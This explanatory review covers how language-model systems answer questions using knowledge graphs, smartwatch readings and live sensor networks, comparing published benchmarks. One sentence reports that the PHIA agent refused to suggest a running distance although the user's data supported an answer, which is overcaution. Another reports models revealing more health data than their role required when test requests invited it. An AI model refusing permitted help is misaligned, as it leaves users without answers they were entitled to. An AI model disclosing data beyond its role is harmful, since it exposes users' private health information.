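By Vectara's grades, 34 answers changed from false to factual and only 3 from factual to false, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the improvement depends on the grader. AIMon's model is the strictest because it penalises an unsupported phrase even when the answer is largely correct.

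A fourth check compared 79 answers with what the tools had returned, and only 54 were faithful to it. (In the remaining case, the system had used no tools and declined to answer.) Of the 25 unfaithful answers, 14 also failed all three factual checks, but 5 passed all three. Those five were probably correct for reasons unrelated to the retrieved evidence, like the lucky guess about the library's closing time.

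Most errors came from long chains in which the model missed a link. Others were arguably not errors. Alsayyed and colleagues found that historically correct answers could count as wrong because the reference answers used modern countries and capitals. For example, "Stuttgart" is a defensible answer when the question asks for the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born, since Ulm belonged to the Kingdom of Württemberg when he was born there in 1879.

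This is good evidence that looking facts up helps, but weak evidence that graphs in particular do. The study did not include a system that searched ordinary documents. The reference texts came mainly from Wikipedia, which the system could read. The 80 questions, which an AI generated and people corrected, are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

Another study covers more specialised knowledge. Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, put 150 questions to five models, using five graphs about drugs, genes, brain regions and mental processes. Each model answered once from memory and once by writing a query that the software then ran. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, first from memory and then with the graph:

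| Model | One hop (50 questions) | Several hops (70) | Broader reasoning (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92 → 95 | 80 → 88 | 78 → 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88 → 90 | 68 → 72 | 65 → 70 |
| Llama 3 | 85 → 88 | 55 → 55 | 52 → 50 |
| Qwen | 83 → 86 | 54 → 54 | 50 → 48 |
| BioGPT | 78 → 80 | 40 → 45 | 38 → 42 |

The reference answers came from running correct queries on the same five graphs, which gives the graph condition an advantage. A correct query always matches the reference, but a model answering from memory is marked wrong if it adds a true fact that the graph lacks. The benchmark can therefore measure how well models query these graphs, but not whether the graphs make their answers more accurate.

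The gains are small given that advantage. Many queries ran but retrieved the wrong information, as often happens with SQL. Of Llama 3's queries, 87% were valid, but only 72% returned the right result. GPT-5.1 did much better, at 96% and 91%.

Sarabadani and colleagues conclude that the graphs substantially reduced hallucinations, but their tables give hallucination rates (7% to 30%) only for answers from memory. Some of the scores may also be rounded or averaged over several runs, since a score of 95% on 50 one-hop questions would mean 47.5 correct answers.

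### When one link is missing

Suppose the triple (Cupertino, time zone, Pacific Standard Time) is missing from the graph. The SPARQL query can still fill in the city, but nothing satisfies its second line, so the store returns no rows. The empty result does not show which line failed. People usually read knowledge graphs as open-world, so the empty result also does not mean that Cupertino has no time zone.

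The graph may still give the answer indirectly, through (Cupertino, located in, California) and (California, time zone, Pacific Standard Time). *Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that systems trained to write queries for complete graphs don't try this route, because the direct relation always worked in training.

Think-on-Graph is more likely to get around a missing fact because the model sees the facts that are there. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is which party holds the majority in the country whose capital is Canberra, but the graph has no "majority party" relation. The model finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) and supplies Albanese's party from memory. With the Apple question, it could continue from Cupertino to California or waste its remaining rounds on Palo Alto and other neighbours.

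Xu and colleagues tested how often such rescues succeed. They took 1,000 questions from each of the two standard sets and randomly deleted a share of the triples on the way to each answer, along with any other direct link between the same two entities. They also built a system, Generate-on-Graph, that lets the model fill the gaps. These are the scores on ComplexWebQuestions with GPT-3.5:

| Needed triples deleted | Think-on-Graph | Generate-on-Graph |
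|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 55.7% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 44.9% |
| 40% | 37.9% | 44.3% |
| 60% | 33.7% | 36.2% |
| 80% | 31.4% | 34.4% |

With no graph, the same model scored 38.8% by reasoning step by step, slightly better than Think-on-Graph did with 40% of the needed triples missing. In an analysis of Think-on-Graph's correct answers, about 70% came straight from the paths it had explored, and fewer than 10% combined a path with the model's own knowledge, so the Canberra example seems to be an exception. ChatKBQA, a trained system that writes formal queries, fell much further than Think-on-Graph, from 76.5% to 39.3% with 40% of the triples missing.

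Generate-on-Graph starts much like Think-on-Graph. The model breaks the question into parts, searches around Apple and then around Cupertino, and finds no time zone. At that point it can choose to generate the missing triple:

1. The software selects the retrieved triples that seem most relevant, such as (Cupertino, located in, California).
2. The model reads them and proposes new triples from its own knowledge, repeating this several times.
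3. The model checks its proposals and keeps the ones it considers most likely to be right.

The triple (Cupertino, time zone, Pacific Standard Time) is now in the context, and the model can answer.

With GPT-4 and 40% of the triples missing, Generate-on-Graph scored 60.4%, compared with 56.1% for Think-on-Graph and 55.6% for Generate-on-Graph with no graph. But generating triples accounts for little of this lead. When Xu and colleagues turned off triple generation in a test with the open model Qwen-1.5, the score fell only from 50.6% to 48.6%. Generate-on-Graph was already ahead on the complete graph, so most of its lead probably comes from better searching. With GPT-3.5 and 60% or more of the triples missing, it too did worse than using no graph.

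Generating triples also brings back the problem of hallucination, which grounding was meant to solve. If the model wrongly writes (Cupertino, time zone, Mountain Standard Time), the invented triple looks just like a real one, and the final answer will be based on it. The only check comes from the model that made the mistake. Xu and colleagues accept that such hallucinations are unavoidable with existing models. Labeling generated triples would be a simple precaution that lets readers see which step comes from the model's memory.

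Random deletion may also make the task look easier than it is. The deleted facts all came from Freebase, a large public graph that has since closed, and many are well known. Real graphs are more likely to lack obscure facts, which models are less likely to recall.

The harm from gaps in a knowledge graph is hardest to see when a question has many right answers. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, use the example of asking what people do with a microwave oven. A system that keeps strictly to a sparse graph might reply only that microwaves reheat food. That answer is true, and the person asking cannot tell that the graph left out cooking and defrosting.

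### Graphs built from text

Most organisations have plenty of documents but no knowledge graph. A language model can build one by reading the documents and writing down triples, but it will miss some.

Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, had small language models extract triples, such as who is whose daughter, from short stories about families. A separate network trained on family relations then used the triples to work out how two people were related. The language models extracted about 71% of the true facts on average. The network was right 60.69% of the time when given the true facts, but only 24.88% with the extracted ones.

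The drop is so steep because a chain needs all of its links. If a model has an independent 71% chance of finding each link, it finds both links of a two-hop chain 50% of the time and all the links of a four-hop chain only 25% of the time. Wrong triples make the results even worse. The language models in this test had only 1 to 4 billion weights, and larger ones should miss fewer links. But even at 95% per link, a four-hop chain would be incomplete almost one time in five.

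GraphRAG, from Microsoft Research, is the best-known method of this kind, though it does more than follow chains. A language model extracts entities and relations from every document. The software then groups closely connected entities into communities, and the model writes a summary of each. The summaries are meant for questions that no single passage can answer because they concern the whole collection, such as what the main complaints are in 5,000 customer letters.

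Early reports may have overstated GraphRAG's gains over ordinary RAG. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), by Zeng and colleagues, finds that the usual tests use irrelevant questions and biased grading. For instance, a language model acting as judge may prefer the longer of two answers. Zeng and colleagues instead drew questions from the graph and the underlying text, and used a grading procedure designed to remove the biases. In these tests, three GraphRAG methods gained less over ordinary RAG than earlier work had reported.

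Wedge and colleagues tried a much simpler graph that needs no extraction of facts. It records which paragraphs belong to which section of a Wikipedia article and which articles link to one another. They tested GPT-5.4 on 510 hard questions, such as one asking for every battle of the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and its victor. The figures are medians of three runs, so the rows need not add up to 510:

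| Tools | Fully correct | Declined to answer | Wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 58 | 363 | 84 |
| Passage search and graph tools | 142 | 177 | 191 |
| None | 174 | 35 | 301 |

The graph tools more than doubled both the number of correct answers and the number of wrong or incomplete ones. Among the questions that the model attempted, the share of fully correct answers hardly changed (41% and 43%). The main effect of the tools was that the model attempted more questions. On a more lenient scale that gives half marks for partly correct answers and deducts marks for errors, the graph version scored 63 points, compared with 40.5 with no tools and 35 with passage search.

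The links may not be the reason the graph version did better, because it could also search article titles and read whole articles, which the passage search could not. The model probably did well without tools because Wikipedia is commonly included in training data. It would not have that advantage with a company's private documents.

### Detecting answers the graph does not support

A model can have the right triples in its context and still give the wrong answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people check answers from three graph systems, including Think-on-Graph. An answer counted as hallucinated if any statement in it contradicted the facts or the retrieved triples, or was not supported by them. On average, 29.65% of the answers were hallucinated.

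In one case, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The triples listed several sponsored events and gave the type "business conference" for one of them, MarketMakers. The model chose Dealmakers Expo instead because the name sounded like a business event.

Their detector, LUCID, uses three kinds of information about an answer. The first is attention, the numbers inside a language model that show how strongly each word it writes draws on each part of the context. The second is how closely each relation resembles the question in meaning, and the third is how the triples connect. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each entity's numbers using those of its neighbours, combines these to estimate the probability that the answer is hallucinated.

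LUCID did better overall than 15 other detectors, but it is far from reliable. Its accuracy averaged about 73% over nine tests, while approving every answer would have been right about 70% of the time. It is more useful for ranking answers by risk. Given one hallucinated and one sound answer, it rated the hallucinated one riskier 72% to 81% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues had a small model answer every question and sent only the cases LUCID flagged as risky to a much larger one. This was about 1% less accurate than using the large model for every question, but cost less than half as much. LUCID only works with open models, because it needs access to a model's attention, which companies do not normally reveal for their commercial models.

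*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) also uses a graph neural network, which checks each proposed answer separately, based on its place in the graph. It needs only the question, the retrieved part of the graph and the proposed answers. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and proposes both Canberra and Sydney, KG-Guard can reject Sydney and keep Canberra.

Here, "hallucinated" means missing from the benchmark's reference list, rather than unsupported. A lucky guess that matches the list is therefore counted as correct, while a supported answer is labelled hallucinated if the list omits it. As a result, KG-Guard learns to predict wrong answers, which are often but not always unsupported.

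Sawczyn and colleagues report the results as F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged answers that are really wrong) and recall $R$ (the share of wrong answers that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

KG-Guard had F1 scores of 82.0 on WebQSP, 87.4 on ComplexWebQuestions and 84.3 on PUGG, a set of Polish questions. About 72% of the answers in the last two sets were wrong, so flagging every answer as wrong would give a precision of 0.72, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 83.5. KG-Guard beats this approach by less than one point on PUGG, but by 16 points on WebQSP.

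KG-Guard's warnings also helped the answering model correct its answers. When the researchers told the model which answers KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again, the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 42.8% to 60.4% on WebQSP, and by similar amounts on the other two datasets. Most of the improvement came from the first retry. Retrying cannot help if the search never retrieved the right answer, because the model sees the same part of the graph each time.

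Neither detector is designed to find errors in the graph itself. Sun and colleagues asked Think-on-Graph where the baseball team with the mascot Phillie Phanatic holds its spring training. It followed the links from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies and then to Bright House Field, the stadium's former name. The graph supported that answer, but because the system displays its path, a person who knows the new name can find the outdated triple and correct it.

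## Wearable devices: answering questions about a person's own measurements

A smartwatch stores readings, whereas a knowledge graph stores facts that somebody has already established. Software has to calculate what the owner wants to know from those readings, such as whether they sleep longer after exercise.

### Why pasting in the readings works badly

The first problem is the length of the data. Google derives up to 34 values a minute from the sensors in its watches, including heart rate, steps and skin temperature. That is up to 48,960 values a day, or about 2.2 million in 45 days. Daily totals and averages are short enough to paste into a prompt, but they leave out details such as when a person's heart rate rose.

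Arithmetic is difficult for a language model even with daily figures. To average a month of sleep, the model has to add about 30 numbers and divide, and it can make a mistake at any step. It also has to detect gaps in the data, because people take their watches off to charge them and sometimes forget to put them back on.

In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested how well nine models answer questions about a table pasted into the prompt. They invented ten people with 45 days of daily readings each, and gave most of the records a problem common in real data, such as missing days or steps counted twice, by a phone and a watch. The models answered ten questions about each person. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, got 63% right, while GPT-6.2 Astra got 96% and Claude Fable 5.2 got 98%.

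The strongest models can therefore read a short daily table well when the questions are simple and give exact dates. On a harder set of questions, described below, the same two models scored only 65% and 67% from pasted tables.

### Three designs

The simplest design gives the model a text description of the readings. PH-LLM, which Google trained from Gemini Ultra 1.0 to coach people on sleep and fitness, uses statistics that cover 30 days, such as the 95th percentile of sleep duration. This can be enough for general coaching, but a model given only monthly statistics cannot work out how many steps somebody took last Tuesday.

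In the second design, a separate network trained on sensor data turns the readings into an embedding. A small program can then use the embedding to estimate, for example, the person's probability of high blood pressure, and pass the estimate to the language model. SensorFM works this way. Other systems connect the sensor network directly to the language model. According to the survey *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026), most of these systems handle only one kind of sensor, and few recordings have matching text to train them on.

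The third design leaves the readings in a table and has the language model write code to analyse them. Ordinary software runs the code and returns the result, much as a database does with SQL. This design suits questions with an exact answer, whereas an embedding is more useful for patterns that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

### One question in PHIA

The best-documented system of the third kind is Google's Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), which Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024) describe in *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*. PHIA has two tables for each person, one with a row per day and one with a row per activity, such as a 5 km run. The language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, can run Python code on the tables and search the web.

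PHIA works in a loop. The model writes down what it needs to find out, issues a tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next. One of the paper's sample questions is "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" With invented readings, the loop might go like this:

1. Plan. The model takes "better" to mean "longer" and decides to compare nights after exercise with other nights.
2. Check the data. It runs code to see which days have readings and finds five.
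3. Calculate. It runs code that averages the two groups of nights.
4. Look up. It searches for how much sleep adults need and finds a recommendation of seven to nine hours.
5. Answer. It combines the averages with the recommendation.

The third step is easy to get wrong. These are the five days, after the software has combined the two tables:

| Day | Exercised | Minutes of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | 400 |
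| Tuesday | no | 450 |
| Wednesday | yes | 390 |
| Thursday | no | 460 |
| Friday | no | 410 |

The table lists each night under the day on which the person woke up. The sleep that followed Monday's exercise is therefore in Tuesday's row, and the code has to move the sleep column up by one:

```
next_night = daily["sleep_minutes"].shift(-1)
next_night.groupby(daily["exercised"]).mean()
```

The result is 455 minutes of sleep after a day with exercise and 400 after a day without it. If the code left out the shift, it would still run without an error, but it would compare 395 minutes with 440, and exercise would appear to go with shorter sleep. Even the correct version needs a row for every date, because `shift` moves the column by one row, not one day. If Wednesday were missing from the table, the code would pair Tuesday with Thursday's sleep.

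A good answer would report that the person slept 55 minutes longer after exercise and that 455 minutes is within the recommended range. It would also warn that two nights of each kind are too few to establish a pattern.

### PHIA's test results

Merrill and colleagues tested the system on more than 4,000 questions, including 4,000 with a numerical answer, such as the average number of steps over the last week. Two experts wrote templates for these numerical questions and code to compute the reference answers. The data came from four synthetic users, generated by a program trained on the records of 30,000 real users. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference to two digits.

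| System | How it works | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PHIA | Writes code in several steps and can search | 84% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Writes code once | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Reasons in text, with a prompt designed for wearable data | 53.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Reasons in text over a pasted table | 22% |
| PH-LLM | Reasons in text | 0% |

PH-LLM could not handle the detailed tables at all. In the three Gemini 1.0 Ultra rows, most of the improvement comes from code. Writing code once raised the score by 52 points, and the loop and search added another 10.

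The other 172 questions were open-ended, such as "What is my fitness like?" Nineteen people spent 650 hours judging the answers and the code. They rated 83% of PHIA's answers at least "fair". Its reasoning averaged 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for the system that wrote code once. The loop helped most with general knowledge and with comparisons to other people, where PHIA could search the web. It made almost no difference on questions about personal averages and records.

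These ratings don't establish that the advice was medically sound, because none of the raters took part as health experts. Twelve of them knew wearable data but had little experience with Python, so they read Gemini's English translation of the code. In interviews, raters said they counted an answer as personalised if it contained the user's numbers. DataGemma's raters may also have favoured answers with statistics.

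PHIA still made many errors. Of its responses that used code, 19.2% contained code that failed, about half the rate of the simpler system (39.5%). When code failed, PHIA could read the error message and try again, but it recovered in only 11.4% of cases. Some responses referred to columns that did not exist. In one case, PHIA refused to suggest how far someone should run, although their recent runs would have supported a reasonable answer.

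Some of the apparent errors came from mistakes in the reference answers. When Kodathala and colleagues recomputed these answers, they found that "the last 7 days" usually covered eight days. Some questions about light sleep had reference answers for total sleep, and a few comparisons were reversed. Their own code could handle 1,837 of the questions, and it matched 94.7% of the reference answers when it used the longer periods but only 78.1% when it followed the questions' wording. As with BIRD's SQL questions, a correct answer could therefore count as wrong, and PHIA's true accuracy could be higher or lower than 84%.

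### Planning the analysis first

The question "Am I getting more fit recently?" is harder to turn into code than a question about last week's steps, because it requires deciding which measurements indicate fitness, how long "recently" is and how many days of data are enough. Google's next system, the Personal Health Agent, makes these decisions in a separate step.

*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Xu and Heydari, 2025) describes specialised agents for data analysis, medical knowledge and coaching, and a fourth component that decides which of them should lead on each question. The data agent writes an analysis plan before it writes any code. For the fitness question, the plan might compare resting heart rate over the last 30 days with the 30 days before, and require at least 20 readings in each period.

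The agent's plans scored 75.6%, compared with 53.7% for the base model alone. An automatic grader, trained on 354 examples from ten data scientists, judged whether each plan fitted the question, used enough data and was statistically valid. The score therefore measures plan quality, not the share of correct answers. For the code, data scientists wrote 173 unit tests, which check whether code gives the right result on a known case. Xu and Heydari report that the agent's code was more reliable than the base model's.

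A unit test could catch the missing shift in the sleep example, but only if its author had thought of that mistake. It would not show whether sleep duration was the right measure of "better".

The whole evaluation used data from about 1,200 Fitbit users and took more than 1,100 hours of work by health experts and users. Both groups mostly ranked the full system above a single agent with the same tools. They also preferred it to a version that always ran all three agents and merged their outputs.

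### Fixed code instead of new code

In *AskWearables*, a language model translates the question into one of eight fixed operations, such as a total, a trend or a comparison with the person's usual range. Tested software, rather than newly written code, then performs the operation and returns the result with any warnings about the data. Some systems for live sensor streams also use fixed operations.

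Kodathala and colleagues compared this with pasting in the table and with tools that let the model fetch any readings it wanted but left the arithmetic to the model. These are the scores for six of the nine models on the 100 questions about invented people:

| Model | Pasted table | Data tools | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 44% | 98% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 72% | 65% | 94% |
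| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Overall, the nine models scored 14 points higher with fixed code than with the pasted table. About half of this gain disappears after excluding both the runs in which a model used up its output limit and a question about trends whose reference answer followed the same rule as the fixed code. Most of the remaining gain was among the weaker models.

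A person had taken 7,409 steps, but gpt-oss-120b answered 11,405 because it added the phone's count to the watch's. The tested code returned the right number because it uses only one device's count per day.

The eight operations do not cover everything people ask. They cannot compute a median, for example, and more than half of PHIA's numerical questions need something they do not offer. On a sample of questions they did cover, fixed code scored 50% and the pasted table 56%. The software sometimes answered a "how many days" question with only "yes" or "no". The study did not include a system that writes its own code, so it does not show which of the two code-based designs is more accurate.

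Fixed code also limits how much health data reaches the model. The pasted table contained 11,630 characters of readings, while the fixed code typically returned 934. When test requests invited the model to reveal more than its role required, it did so in 55% of runs with the pasted table and 0.3% with fixed code. The three newest commercial models almost never did so with either method.

### SensorFM: estimates from a trained network

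Some questions can't be answered with a known formula. For example, nobody knows how to calculate from a watch's readings whether its owner has high blood pressure, but the readings may contain clues. In *SensorFM*, Liu and McDuff (2026) announced a network that Google trained to find such clues in more than a trillion minutes of data from five million people. That total apparently counts each of the five kinds of sensor separately, since the 175 million day-long samples contain only about 252 billion minutes.

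The training needed no diagnoses. The software hid parts of each recording, and the network learned to reconstruct them from the rest. Recordings also often have missing readings, so the network treated these gaps like the hidden parts. The training scored its reconstructions only where a true reading existed.

Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, tested the resulting embeddings on 35 tasks with 13,985 people. For each task, they trained a simple formula to make an estimate from the embedding. These formulas beat ones based on conventional summaries of the readings in 34 tasks, but they beat ones that used only facts such as age, sex and body mass index in just 24 of 30.

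The accuracy of the estimates varies widely. Given one person with high blood pressure and one without, SensorFM ranks the first as more likely to have it about 79% of the time. The figure is 76% for diabetes and 73% for symptoms of depression. Its estimates of age have a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. Its estimates of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, have a correlation of only 0.27, so they account for about 7% of the variation between people. Narayanswamy and colleagues intend the estimates for screening, not diagnosis.

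SensorFM can also fill gaps in the readings. When the researchers hid one hour of a day's readings, the totals after filling were 99.7% accurate for daily steps and 99.9% for time in deep sleep. These results are less impressive than they sound, because losing an hour removes only about 6% of the steps if someone walks evenly through a 16-hour day. Filling in an hour is also much easier than reconstructing a whole day when the watch wasn't worn.

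SensorFM grounds the Personal Health Agent by adding its estimates to the agent's context. Gemini 3 Flash wrote health summaries for 31 real people from three sets of information, and four physicians rated them. The first set contained the person's age, other basic facts and daily readings. The second added SensorFM's estimates, and the third instead added actual results such as laboratory tests. Summaries with the estimates scored significantly better than those from the first set. Scores did not differ significantly between summaries with estimates and those with actual results.

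This does not show that the estimates are as good as laboratory tests. Thirty-one people are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the physicians often disagreed with one another. The comparison was also uneven, because the actual results covered only metabolic markers while the estimates included mental health and sleep. The estimates also come from another model, so a summary can repeat them accurately and still be wrong about the person.

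### What correct arithmetic leaves unsettled

The accuracy of an answer depends on the watch's data, even when the code is perfect. A watch's algorithm infers deep sleep from movement and heart rate, so a correctly calculated average is still an average of estimates. Manufacturers also calculate their figures differently. If a new watch reads resting heart rate three beats per minute higher than the old one, its owner may seem to have become less fit. *AskWearables* therefore works out a person's usual range separately for each device.

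Days when the device isn't worn cause the same problem as missing values in SQL. One of the invented people had 29,680 recorded steps in a week, but three days of data were missing. If those days resembled the other four, the true total was 51,940. The fixed code returned a warning that the total was unknown, but Llama 3.3 70B still gave 29,680 as the answer.

A warning helps only if the model uses it, and models did so less often on real data. For eight questions about real Fitbit users, "unknown" was the only correct answer because days were missing. Six models gave that answer in 12 of 48 runs with the pasted table, but in only 3 of 48 with fixed code.

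Filled-in readings carry the same risk as generated triples in a knowledge graph, because later code treats them as measurements unless the table marks them as filled in. Somebody might take off the watch for a football match, and the software might fill the gap with readings typical of a quiet afternoon. If they later ask why they slept badly, the table will show no exercise that day. *AskWearables* avoids this by leaving gaps empty.

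The last difficulty is identifying cause and effect. The person in the sleep example slept longer after exercise, but the exercise may not be the reason. They may exercise on days when they finish work early, which also gives them more time to sleep. If so, advice to exercise more would do little for their sleep.

The examples that Merrill and colleagues gave PHIA to imitate don't guard against this kind of mistake. In one, the model computes how resting heart rate correlates with four aspects of sleep over 31 days. The highest correlation is 0.36, with REM sleep, and the model tells the user that resting heart rate tends to rise slightly with deep and REM sleep. If the two were unrelated, a correlation that large would occur about 5% of the time, and testing four correlations makes such a result more likely. A better way to find out whether exercise helps one person sleep is to toss a coin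 each morning for several weeks to decide whether to exercise, then compare sleep after days with and without exercise.

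## Live sensor networks: buses, buildings and cold storage

A smartwatch measures one person, who usually asks about the past. A bus fleet, a hospital ward or a refrigerated warehouse has many sensors, and the people in charge often need to know what is happening now. Before doing any arithmetic, a system may have to decide which sensors to read and whether their latest readings are still accurate.

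### A slow heartbeat in 17 million rows

Patherya, Dhekne and Romero (2025), in *Flash-Fusion*, describe a system that answers ordinary questions about tables of sensor readings. In their main example, a technician wants to know whether a patient had any episodes of bradycardia, a heart rate below 60 beats per minute. A heart monitor that records voltage 200 times a second produces about 17 million rows a day, and none of them contains a heart rate. A program has to derive it:

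1. Find the sharp peak that each heartbeat leaves in the trace.
2. Measure the interval between neighbouring peaks.
3. Convert each interval to beats per minute.
4. Flag the stretches below 60.

If two peaks are 240 readings apart, the interval is 1.2 seconds and the heart rate is 60/1.2 = 50, which counts as bradycardia.

A day's readings are too long to paste into the prompt. They come to about 86 million tokens, and the model that Patherya and colleagues tested can take only 1.1 million. Feeding the readings in batches would cost over $430 per question. Summaries of the batches are shorter but may leave out a brief slow period.

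Free-form code, which PHIA also uses, keeps the readings out of the prompt, but it might compare the voltage with 60 and return an answer unrelated to heart rate.

Step-by-step prompting has the model reason in words before and between pieces of code. This can improve the plan, but software can't reliably check a plan written in prose. The program might average the heart rate over the whole day, so that 20 minutes at 50 beats per minute only lower the average to 74.7 if the rate is otherwise 75. Or it might wrongly assume 250 readings a second, which makes the 240-reading interval 0.96 seconds long and the heart rate 62.5, just above the limit.

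### Building and checking a plan

In Flash-Fusion, the model chooses from 24 typed operators instead of writing code. Each operator is a fixed processing step with declared inputs and outputs. For example, one splits a table at a threshold and takes a column, a comparison, a threshold and a label for the resulting group. *AskWearables* also uses fixed operations, but Flash-Fusion can chain its operators into longer calculations.

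Suppose somebody asks of a bus, "Is the northern half of the route rougher than the south?" The system works as follows:

1. Describe the table. Software lists each column's name, type and basic statistics, such as the median. The model sees this profile but not the rows.
2. Check the scope. The system links "northern half" to latitude and "rougher" to the variance of the bus's acceleration. If the table neither contains a quantity nor allows the operators to derive it, the system declines to answer. A question about which stop has the most boardings ends here, because no column counts passengers.
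3. Look for a plan to reuse. If an earlier question needed the same operators in the same order, the system takes that sequence.
4. Otherwise, write a new plan. The model chooses the operators and fills in their inputs.
5. Validate the plan. Software checks that every operator and column exists, that the types match, and that each step uses only what earlier steps have produced.
6. Run the plan on the full table.

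For the bus, the plan has four operators:

| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| Select readings above the median latitude | 609 northern readings |
| Select readings at or below it | 610 southern readings |
| Average the acceleration variance in each group | 0.3703 north, 0.1631 south |
| Compare the averages | North higher by 0.2072 |

If the model put the comparison before the averaging, validation would reject the plan because there would be no averages to compare.

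Validation cannot show whether the plan answers the question the person had in mind. Acceleration also varies more when a driver brakes and pulls away often, so the northern half may have more traffic lights rather than a worse road. Flash-Fusion's answer includes the measure it used and where it divided the route, so the person can at least object to those choices.

After a successful run, the system stores the sequence of operators without the columns, thresholds or answer. When somebody later asks which side of the route is bumpier, a smaller model fills in the columns and thresholds, and the software validates the plan again and runs it on the current table. Reusing a stored answer would take even less computation, but the answer could be out of date.

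### Accuracy, delay and cost

Patherya and colleagues tested Flash-Fusion on movement data from 51 people, 26 million rows of heart traces, and bus data they collected themselves. The bus data contains 2,648 rows of positions and acceleration statistics, covering 2 hours and 14 minutes on a university's busiest route. Each dataset had 20 questions, plus two paraphrases of each question. A language model graded the answers. When the data could not answer a question, only a refusal counted as correct.

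| System | How it works | Correct | Seconds per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Fusion | Runs validated plans | 92.2% | 3.3 | $0.24 |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning and code | 76.1% | 21.2 | $1.14 |
| AutoIOT | Writes and revises a program | 40.3% | 544.5 | $17.09 |
| HARGPT | Reads a sample of raw readings | 27.8% | 165.1 | $55.67 |
| LLMSense | Reads summaries of batches | 25.7% | 75.1 | $83.31 |

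ReAct got over 95% of the simple questions and the unanswerable ones right, but less than 70% of those that needed several steps or a prediction. Flash-Fusion's advantage is therefore mostly on the harder questions.

The low cost depends on reusing plans. Without reuse, accuracy was 93.9%, but 1,000 questions cost $1.87, more than with ReAct. The test also favored reuse because two-thirds of the questions were paraphrases.

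The fixed operators do not explain the whole lead in accuracy either. When the researchers also removed the filter that hides irrelevant operators, and then the planner's instructions and worked examples, accuracy fell to 74.4%, slightly below ReAct. Every system used Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model, for planning and writing code. A stronger model might write more reliable code.

Although the paper is about sensor streams, Flash-Fusion loads a finished table for each question. It can calculate how rough a route was, but it cannot yet monitor incoming readings and alert a dispatcher. Patherya and colleagues leave that to future work.

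### Choosing which sensors to read

Flash-Fusion also assumes that somebody has already collected the right data. On a campus with 2,510 cameras, processing every picture would take far too much computation, so a system must first choose which cameras to use. *IoT-Brain* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes this choice. One of its examples is a search for a backpack lost somewhere between a library and a hospital.

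Language models plan camera coverage badly on their own. When Zhou and colleagues gave a model raw map data, its plans covered almost none of the routes. With a readable version of the map, its plans covered only 26% of the routes on tasks that involved several places, and up to 45% of the camera coverage was redundant.

IoT-Brain divides the work between language models and ordinary software:

1. Draft a route. A language model identifies the library, the hospital and the places between them, such as a lift.
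2. List the assumptions. The route may assume, for example, that the library has a suitable exit.
3. Check them. The system looks up each assumption in a map of places, doors, paths and camera views. If the library has several exits, it keeps one with a walkable path to the hospital.
4. Choose the cameras. An ordinary algorithm looks for the smallest set that covers the route. If camera 1 sees sections A and B of a corridor, camera 2 sees B and C, and camera 3 sees C and D, it needs only cameras 1 and 3.
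5. Follow the target. An image model finds the backpack in the first view, and software predicts when it will reach the next camera and turns that camera on in time.

The researchers call the third step "verify-before-commit" because the system checks the plan before it uses any cameras. They tested the system, IoT-Brain, on TopoSense-Bench, their set of 5,250 questions about the campus. On the hardest kind, which combined indoor and outdoor routes, IoT-Brain succeeded 46.1% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a system that wrote a complete plan without checking it. Without the checking step, IoT-Brain's success rate on tasks involving several places fell below 10%.

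They also conclude that making assumptions without checking them is worse than making none. The evidence for this is weak because the success rates were close, at 5.1% with unchecked assumptions and 6.4% without the assumption step.

In the real deployment, they tested three methods on 587 recorded routes:

| Method | Tasks completed | Time | Data sent | Frames processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule based on walking speed | 3.61% | 403 s | 0.138 GB | 179 |
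| IoT-Brain | 49.84% | 414 s | 0.131 GB | 166 |
| All potentially relevant cameras at once | 65.64% | 928 s | 0.540 GB | 704 |

IoT-Brain completed about three-quarters as many tasks as the third method with about a quarter of the data. Even the third method failed on a third of the tasks, so choosing cameras is not the only difficulty. Vague descriptions, poor light and blocked views also caused failures. An answer that takes seven minutes may also come too late to catch someone taking the backpack.

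The check also depends on an accurate map. If somebody locked a door this morning, a route through it may still pass, and a broken camera may still count as covering its corridor. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that sites with frequent sensor outages would need continual updates.

### Late, missing, drifting and stuck readings

Even the right sensor can give a misleading reading. A refrigerator's thermometer might go wrong in these ways:

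| Fault | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Late | A reading from 14:00 arrives at 14:20 | Compare the time of measurement with the current time |
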